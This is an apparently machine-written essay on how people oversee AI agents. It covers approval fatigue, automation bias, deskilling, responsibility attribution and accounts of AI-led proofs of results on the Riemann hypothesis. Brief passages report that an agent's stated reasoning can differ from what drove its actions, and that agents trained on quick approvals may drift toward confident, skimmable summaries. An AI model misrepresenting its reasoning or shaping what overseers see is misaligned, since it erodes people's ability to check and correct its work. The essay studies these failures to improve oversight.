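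*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Real queries give the manager some causal power, but even many of them may still leave the manager without the other three. Epistemic access is missing in the question about random effects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes it as knowing enough about the system, its present state, the possible interventions and their consequences.

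### Who writes the questions

The agent usually decides what to ask and how to word it. It might ask "Shall I leave out the waterlogged fields?", which sounds like good practice, or "Shall I test only the fields where the fertiliser is most likely to work?", which sounds like cheating. If the fertiliser tends to fail in waterlogged fields, both questions can lead to the same two designs, and the oracle account treats them as equivalent, but a manager may well answer them differently.

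The agent may also never ask the manager about the most important choice. If it gives the fertiliser to the sunnier plots without asking, the experiment will be worthless even if the manager answers every other question well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents control how people see their work, and that putting a human in the loop helps only if that person can inspect the work independently. It also describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. If an agent asks about everything, users can therefore miss an important choice almost as easily as if the agent had never mentioned it.

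The right to interrupt is a partial remedy, since Chiodo and colleagues count unasked contributions as input, but the manager has to know that there is a reason to interrupt. A map of the plots drawn from the farm's own records would help more than another summary from the agent. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish people who could in principle judge without the machine from people whose judgement depends on what the machine shows them. Their example of the second is a surgeon who sees the edges of tissue through an augmented-reality display. If the display is wrong, the surgeon's judgement is likely to be wrong in the same way.

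### Do more questions make a system safer?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the set-ups which rely most on human input have the greatest potential to be safe and reliable. Each additional genuine query gives the person more influence over the result and another chance to bring in their values. The person can also notice a fault before the machine has finished. Each query also requires the machine to put some of its work into words, so as queries increase, people can read more of a process that used to be a black box.

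Chiodo and colleagues support this with the case of SCHUFA, a German company that supplied lenders with credit scores. The lenders formally made the final decision, but they relied so heavily on the scores that the researchers count the arrangement as trivial monitoring. A bank can give little thought to a score by accepting everyone above some threshold, but it would have been harder to give so little thought to a question such as what information should stand in for a missing credit history.

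This argument is good when the bank has information about the applicant that the machine lacks, but much weaker when the person doesn't understand the questions. If the agent's own choice between fixed and random effects was sound, asking the manager can only make the design worse, whereas trivial monitoring would not have changed it. The manager is also unlikely to spot a statistical fault, though a series of baffling questions might be a reason to stop the work and call a statistician.

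Another weakness of the claim about transparency is that a machine can do any amount of work between questions. If the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof had stopped to ask twenty questions, the exchanges would have filled only a page or two, though the run lasted for days. The questions also may not reflect the real reasons for the machine's choices. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its actions.

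Chiodo and colleagues accept part of this. They list fatigue and accumulating bias among the ways long interactions fail, and warn that many small exchanges may hardly change the output. Their argument is best read as a claim about what human input could achieve. In the wheat experiment, it supports asking the manager what the fertiliser is for and how much the company can spend, and sending the question about random effects to someone else.

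### Explaining an outcome and answering for it

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an "unavoidable trade-off" between explaining an outcome and assigning responsibility for it. More real queries add branches to the tree, which makes a run harder to predict, and they treat predicting what will happen as equivalent to explaining what has happened. The person's answers change what the machine does next, and the machine's questions change how the person sees the problem. People may therefore be unable to tell, even from a complete log, whose contribution caused a failure. In endpoint action, by contrast, the person who made the final choice is easy to identify.

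People can sometimes explain an outcome they could not have predicted. For example, anyone who saw a coin toss can explain why one team batted first, though nobody could have predicted the toss. In the oracle model the machine is deterministic, so an investigator who has the log can rerun it with one answer changed and see what happens. A real system may also use random numbers, which its developers would have to record. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) builds on comparisons of this kind, and measures how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative.

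A vote can be partly responsible for a result even when it wasn't decisive. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give each contribution a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before this one became decisive. Suppose the first design for the wheat experiment needs 11 of the twenty votes and gets 15. Four other votes would have to change before any one of the 15 became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/5.

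The rerun does become difficult when the changed answer leads to a question the manager never saw, because the investigator then has to guess what the manager would have said or follow every branch. If the changed answer was the first of twenty, up to 524,288 paths remain. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it makes the outcome harder to explain and responsibility harder to assign at the same time. Chiodo and colleagues themselves say that gaps in responsibility arise because the person's role becomes harder to explain.

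Asking more questions during a computation may reveal more of the machine's intermediate work but make it harder to isolate what the person contributed. This looks like a trade-off within explainability because the word is used for both. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, also suggests that people are likely to judge an event a better explanation of an outcome if they consider it more responsible for that outcome.

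Other cases that Chiodo and colleagues discuss suggest that explanation and responsibility can each exist without the other. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators reconstructed the crash in great detail. The system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver still bore all the criminal liability. British courts, however, have made several employers share liability for a worker's asbestos disease without knowing whose fibres caused it. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for entangled human and machine decisions, which depends on being able to assign responsibility without first explaining the outcome.

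Finding the cause is only part of assigning responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone. It notes that moral responsibility usually requires understanding the situation as well as having a causal link to the outcome. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. In the wheat experiment, investigators might find from a log that the manager's answer about random effects ruined the design. The manager would have caused the failure, but much of the blame would belong to whoever decided to ask someone who couldn't understand the question.

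## How do people steer work that they cannot follow?

The wheat experiment was invented, but there are now real records of people directing machine research they could not follow. In one, a specialist chose the ideas for a proof. In another, a person with no mathematical training mostly told the machine to keep going.

### Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge directed Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without mastering large parts of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's statement describing the work.

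Alpöge started from a toy setting, a simplified version of the real problem. He decided to combine two quite different ideas present there, one of which was new and gave a very simple route to a famous weaker result. He then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From that point, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

His example of what Claude added needs some background. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves over finite number systems. That version comes down to showing that a curve doesn't have too many points. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every one of the points. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, and if it vanishes m times over at each of N points, every point uses up m of them:

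mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can therefore vanish ten times over at no more than 100 points. Vanishing several times over at a point means that the polynomial's derivatives are zero there too. The method fails for the original hypothesis because whole numbers have no derivatives.

The toy setting suggested a substitute, a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain would replace one extra vanishing. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then asked what else the length could have been. The square root does look natural in hindsight, since the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this weighted count differs from X by not much more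 than √X. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge's dated list of steps begins on 6 October 2026 with OpenAI's announcement about a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends 41 days later with the generalised hypothesis. So part of his contribution may have been to see what a rival company's result could be used for.

### Two readings of Alpöge's role

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that an exceptional mathematician drove the process and shaped its result over months. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who said that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Konstantin Kakaes similarly writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human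 guide's expertise.

Others give Alpöge much less credit. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports the view that Claude proved the hypothesis and Alpöge merely started the process. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls the proof the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. That could be true even if Alpöge's choices were essential, because someone who is worse than an AI at solving problems can still choose the right one for it to work on.

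Alpöge's statement fits both readings, since he credits himself with the direction and Claude with most of what followed. It is also one participant's account of one successful attempt. Other number theorists can't yet say how much his ideas contributed, because they can't make sense of his outline. One told Quanta that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. A better test would be to give the same model the same problem without an expert. Anthropic had done something close to that a few months earlier.

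### Sixty agents and a non-mathematician

Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate copies of the model working from written briefs. Anthropic describes Sumner's input as mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself".

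Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from the logs without human editing, gives Sumner a somewhat larger role. One copy of Claude, the coordinator, talked with Sumner and wrote the briefs. Sumner offered three mathematical ideas, none of which led to anything new, and asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator proposed a ladder of six rungs, from a modest checking tool to the hypothesis itself, and Sumner replied, "Let's do all rungs now."

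The coordinator had labelled the top of the ladder a moonshot. The subagent that tried it failed, but found that an object that had to be positive for the approach to work was often negative. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", and the coordinator proposed using the obstacle to limit how many zeros could lie off the line.

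The proposal used a matrix that anyone can compute from the primes. Its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, can be positive or negative. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair accounts for at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The coordinator told a subagent called E2 to count the negative eigenvalues. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, the transcript of E2's three and a half hours of work, shows that this approach yielded nothing because there were no negative eigenvalues in any case E2 computed.

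E2 counted the positive ones instead. Suppose a stretch contains N zeros, of which n lie on the line and the rest form p pairs off it, and the matrix has P positive eigenvalues. Then:

P ≤ n + p

N ≥ n + 2p

Doubling the first line and subtracting the second gives n ≥ 2P − N. E2 argued from the primes that P is at least about three quarters of N, so at least about half the zeros lie on the critical line.

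Sumner then wrote, "Push it to 2/3." Another subagent reached 2/3 using an inequality discouraged in its brief, and a small refinement brought the figure to 67.2%. In its account, Claude calls the human part "thin in content and decisive in direction". "Decisive" may be generous, since the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that Sumner would ask for two thirds. But Sumner's messages did determine which attempts were made, including the failed moonshot that led to the result.

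Anthropic's mathematicians Ralph Furman and Alpöge then studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it, which Sumner could not have done. A note in the resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

Alpöge's run proved the Riemann hypothesis after Sumner's had failed to, which is some evidence for Marcus's reading. The evidence isn't strong, because Alpöge may have had a better model and certainly had OpenAI's October announcement, which did not exist when Sumner tried.

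OpenAI's October release needed even less direction. Torres cites Quanta's count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), gives 372 papers, and the figure given earlier was 722. The counts may differ because people counted different things or counted at different dates. OpenAI named no human author on any of the papers. When Quanta asked about one of them, a spokesperson said it came from everyone at the company.

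A person who writes one prompt chooses the problem and then decides whether to publish the answer. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this is trivial monitoring, no matter how good the mathematics is.

### Directing research inside AI companies

AI companies now run much of their own research this way. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that "led" here means the AI does most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

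The share had been under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Bodkin and colleagues make a more basic objection: the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the work. A researcher who traces every step of an experiment and one who glances at the final graph both count as supervising.

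OpenAI also publishes its agents' success rates, which Bodkin and colleagues say are grouped by estimated task length. These figures help a manager decide where to assign people. If agents usually succeed at short tasks and often fail at long ones, a team could leave the short ones to the agents and spend the time saved on the rest.

They are less informative about whether anyone is in control. Both companies also publish figures on how often people intervene, which Bodkin and colleagues consider the closest available proxy for human understanding. But an intervention counts the same whether someone read the code and spotted a fault or saw a failed run and asked for another try. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because people intervene less both when the work improves and when they stop checking it.

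Some people who steer such work have largely stopped looking at the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People who stop reading code may also lose the skill to read it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a coming stage in which Claude itself starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". When Cherny wrote this, Anthropic was one step short of that stage.

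### What people can steer by

Monitoring by exception works only if a person can tell that something is exceptional. The record of Sumner's run shows which signals were available to someone who could not read the mathematics.

The clearest checks came from cases with known answers. The coordinator included a control in nearly every research brief, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. If an argument also "proves" the hypothesis for that function, the argument is wrong, and a person can learn this without following the argument. A checking tool based on such controls rejected all 106 ideas left over from an earlier session.

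Passing the controls is weaker evidence. One referee, a subagent told to break E2's proof, added hundreds of artificial zeros off the line to try to make E2's method give a false answer. The method never gave one, but the same referee found a false premise in the write-up and proposed a repair, which another subagent then made rigorous. A simple case can also leave out what makes the real problem hard, as Stepanov's did because it had derivatives. Alpöge's toy setting did carry over, but he could not have known that from the toy setting alone.

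Milestones let a person follow progress without following the work, provided that the steps are the right ones. The six-rung ladder had the wrong steps. Within half an hour, the subagent on the fifth rung had shown that reaching it would be as hard as proving the hypothesis itself, which was the sixth. A percentage can mislead in a similar way, because people can mistake 67.2% for two thirds of a proof. The coordinator told Sumner that results of this kind are no evidence for or against the hypothesis. Even a proof that the share approaches 100% would leave room for infinitely many exceptions.

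Sumner had already misread the run once, when many early attempts failed at the same obstacle and Sumner took this as a sign of momentum. The coordinator answered that locating a wall was not the same as "finding a door". An agent less inclined to correct its user could have said nothing, and Sumner had no independent way to notice the mistake.

Predictions help if somebody writes them down before the result arrives. The brief for E2 named three possible outcomes, and E2 returned a fourth, so even before anyone had checked the proof, the coordinator learned that it had misunderstood the problem. Predictions can also show which part of an argument is in doubt. A referee of the two-thirds argument put the probability that its new lemma was correct at 99% or more, but the probability for the whole claim at only about 40%, because the claim relied on background that nobody had yet examined closely.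 An overseer who knew no mathematics could have used those two numbers to decide what an expert should read first.

But an agent's forecasts are a poor guide to when to give up. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of such an effort proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A manager who used that forecast to decide what to fund would not have funded this project, though one unlikely success doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouragement helped because Claude was too sceptical of its own chances.

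Overseers can use surprising results to decide what to check, because a surprise means that either the result or the expectation is wrong, and only further checking can settle which. When E2 reported its theorem, the coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and named two places where the error might be. Within ten minutes, it had three referees at work who could not read one another's reports. None of them found an error in the part they had been given.

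Surprise also depends on knowing what to expect. The suggestion of √X lifts astonished Alpöge, but Sumner would have seen it as just another formula. The ability to be surprised is probably the main thing an expert adds to this kind of steering, because a non-expert can get the other signals from an honest summary.

Anyone can see where the effort goes and redirect it. Of the 60 subagents, 30 made attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused, 13 checked other agents' work, and two supplied the core ideas. A manager could ask for more checking or a wider range of attempts without understanding any of them. But activity is a bad measure of progress, and a manager who shut down quiet agents to save money would have lost the best idea of the run. The subagent behind the two-thirds result was silent for an hour and a half, then spent another hour on numerical experiments. It wrote down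 the key lemma a little over three hours after its launch, and an infrastructure error stopped it four minutes later. The coordinator read what it had written and restarted the subagent.

Nearly all these signals reached Sumner through the coordinator, which usually read the subagents' final messages and not their files. It made mistakes when relaying information, such as crediting one repair to the wrong referee. The referees were copies of the same model and so liable to make the same mistakes, which made their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated experts. The coordinator recognised this and wrote, when the final draft was ready, that "the next reader should be a person."

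### Does human direction still improve the work?

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so much new mathematics no longer needs step-by-step human guidance. The Riemann proof is the best recent evidence that guidance can still matter, but it doesn't show which kind helps.

Sumner's run gives some idea of how people might steer such work, because the coordinator wrote down its instructions. In Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude reports that at both creative steps the coordinator chose the target and supplied useful background but was wrong about the method, and the subagent succeeded by departing from its instructions. If E2 had followed its instructions strictly, it would have stopped when it found no negative eigenvalues to count.

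The briefs still mattered, because the coordinator had chosen the matrix that E2 worked on and correctly identified where the argument for one half lost strength. Alpöge similarly chose the ideas and the setting, and Claude then proposed details such as the length of the chain. In both cases, direction seems to have helped more at the start of a line of work than near its end.

These are only two projects, and both succeeded at something. The coordinator was also a copy of Claude, so its mistakes are weak evidence about how well a human expert would have written the briefs. Someone like Alpöge might have directed E2 to the positive eigenvalues from the start.

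Choosing what to work on also depends on what people value, and they disagree about that even in mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this complaint weak, and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Ramanujan, whose discoveries nobody had requested either. But Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because people who understood the new ideas could use them for other things. He concedes that this argument fails for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI too.

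So the case for human direction is strongest in choosing the aim of the work and weakest in choosing the next step once the aim is clear. Sumner's run suggests that there may be little in between for people to direct. A program that sent "keep going" every few hours might have replaced many of Sumner's messages, and the coordinator had already thought of aiming for two thirds. People still decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth the computing time and that the result was fit to publish.

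## Do people in the loop catch errors or improve results?

In both attempts on the Riemann hypothesis, a machine did most of the work and a person stepped in now and then. Engineers have run power networks and chemical plants in much the same way for decades. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement deprives people of the practice they need to step in.

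### Practice and attention

Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

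Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

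Bainbridge also pointed out that when engineers install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has to use that same judgement to decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, but their successors would never have learned how.

### Learning less with an assistant

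In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

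Programmers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing faults in code, which people need when they review a machine's program. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted programmers learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them alone.

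Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the answer, scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

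The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents demand even less of the user, but they didn't test any. They also studied people who failed to learn something, whereas Bainbridge was mostly describing people who forget. On forgetting, eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a study of 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors' detection rate was about six percentage points lower after they got used to working with AI. They were also doing more procedures by then, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

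*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, across controlled experiments, AI often improves people's performance on the task at hand but leaves their later performance without it unchanged or worse. The result varies greatly with how people interact with the system.

### Doctors with a failing aid

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI aid stops working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recounts that researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last stage, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

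The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

When the aid was 0% reliable, a physician could be right only by disagreeing with it, so the physicians must have rejected its advice in at least 58% of cases. Yet most of them never reported that it had deteriorated. It seems that people can repeatedly reject a machine's wrong answers and still believe that it basically works. In the first stage, when the aid was 90% reliable, anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 90%, nine points more than the physicians did.

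One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards the first one they see. It did not improve performance. In the last stage this group scored 52%, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

Forcing may not have helped because having a view of your own doesn't tell you which of two conflicting answers to trust. If a doctor is unsure about a heart sound and the machine has usually been right, it makes sense to switch to the machine's answer, but this leads to an error when the machine is wrong. That wouldn't explain why the group did worse. If the researchers split the physicians evenly, each group had only 24 people, so some of the 13-point gap may be due to chance.

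The trial covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The aid also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice, though a gradual failure would presumably be harder to notice.

### Missing an error, deferring to it, and overruling a correct machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier work in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems the system had missed or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55%, even when the information they needed to catch the error was available.

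Such figures combine people who never saw the error with people who saw it but deferred to the machine. A radiologist who doesn't see a tumour may need more training or a better image, while one who sees it and defers may need more confidence, or an employer who doesn't punish disagreement. A radiologist can also wrongly overrule the machine, and might then do better to leave that kind of case to it.

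Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking people to record an answer before they see the machine's. If the machine is wrong and a person changes a right answer to a wrong one, the person deferred to it. If the machine is wrong and so are both of the person's answers, the person usually never saw the error. If the machine is right and the person's final answer is wrong, the person overruled it. Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which can therefore help researchers measure these failures even where it doesn't prevent them.

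Correcting one failure can make another worse, because people who challenge a machine more often will also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose the machine is right with probability q, the person corrects a share c of its errors, and the person wrongly rejects a share r of its correct answers. Then:

accuracy together = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)c

The machine alone scores q, so the person improves the result only if (1 − q)c is greater than qr, which means:

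c / r > q / (1 − q)

To improve on a machine that is right 90% of the time, a person must correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which they reject its correct answers. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. If the physicians in the trial's first stage corrected 58% of the aid's errors, as they did in the last stage, they would have had to reject about 16% of its correct answers to end up at 81% accuracy. The corrections would have added about six percentage points to the aid's accuracy, and the rejections would have subtracted about 15.

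### When combinations beat the better partner

The same arithmetic helps to explain a pattern across many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

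People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team tested people on two tasks, using the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it suggested. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust a machine. To beat the AI's accuracy in either task, people had to correct its errors at more than about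 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected its correct answers, and they did so only with the birds.

The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone when people chose between fixed options (effect size −0.27). They did slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

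Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and reports similar results. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone.

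For the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that dividing it caused the improvement.

The discouraging half of the pattern is more relevant now, because machines outperform people at many more tasks than they did when most of these experiments took place. According to a JAMA essay covered in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), in some parts of medicine autonomous AI will quite possibly overtake doctors who use AI.

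Average accuracy isn't always the right test, however. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the human-AI combination with people alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may also be worth having if the errors they stop are much worse than the ones they add.

### Chess partners

Chess players have worked with computers for longer than almost anyone. In "freestyle" chess, players may use any computer help they like, and human–computer teams are called centaurs. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, concludes with reservations that centaurs did better than engines playing alone in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* later used a stronger program, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves from that period. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they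 chose the move Stockfish rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

As chess engines improved, the human contribution narrowed. In a 2014 tournament, after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs (people playing with engines) led pure engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Twenty of those wins came with the white pieces, which move first. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. People also chose between moves that the engines rated equally and decided which lines to examine for longer.

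Players could also trust the engines too much. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move but played something else, after several engines rated the move as no better than a draw. His opponent, William Fuller, spotted the move while waiting, because the engine Komodo was analysing it. When somebody later ran another engine, Houdini, on the position, it took 80 minutes to favour the move, and then only slightly.

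In correspondence chess, players may use engines and have almost unlimited time. By 2023 it had become hard for a person to make any visible difference, and strong events now regularly end without a single win. Jon Edwards, then the new 32nd world champion, reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he won the title with only two more wins than losses, and that one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

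This doesn't prove that the person adds nothing, because every player had an engine, and two nearly perfect players would be expected to draw. Edwards thought people might still find very long plans that engines overlook, and tried one in the championship. The plan was to make an opponent push one pawn forward three squares. The first square took 37 moves. The second would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards changed plans, and the game was drawn.

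More contests between centaurs (people playing with the help of engines) and engines alone could help settle whether people improve the results, but there have been few. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for centaur players, counted only three notable tournaments in the previous decade, the last in 2017.

### How agents wear overseers down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents are in a worse situation than chess players, who choose to study a position closely and have only one board to look at. They argue that current designs add to the problem, and sum up the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than they can read them and keeps asking for permission.

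The approval fatigue described earlier sets in because an agent's users have too much to read, whereas Bainbridge's operators stopped paying attention because almost nothing happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present but unnoticed long before any particular failure.

People take shortcuts when an agent's work is hard to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. If a company counts quick approvals as a sign of success, training can push the agent towards confident summaries that are easy to skim.

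Many of the proposed remedies change the agent itself. Developers could have users record their own view first, or ask them at risky points what evidence would change their mind. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it all for review at once, instead of interrupting at every step. Software could check whatever needs no judgement, so that people have more attention for the rest.

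Employers would also have to reorganise the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, and they would bar people from reviewing work they benefit from approving. Employers could also monitor reviewers for signs that they may have stopped reading, such as shorter review times with unchanged approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

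Both they and Neely recommend planting known errors to see who catches them. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors and a reviewer finds 15, along with 30 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewer catches about 75% and has probably missed about ten real errors. Bainbridge opposed making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. That objection applies less to planting a few errors for measurement. The bigger limitation is that somebody has to know how to construct the errors, so the method reveals little about mistakes that nobody would recognise.

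### What trials say about the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues didn't run an experiment, but other researchers have tested some of the same ideas. Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound trial, but an earlier paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported that it can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that use cognitive forcing.

Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases, and half of the physicians received AI suggestions with errors planted in three of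 the cases. The wrong suggestions misled them, though they were free to ignore the AI. Since all the physicians had taken the training, the trial can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse.

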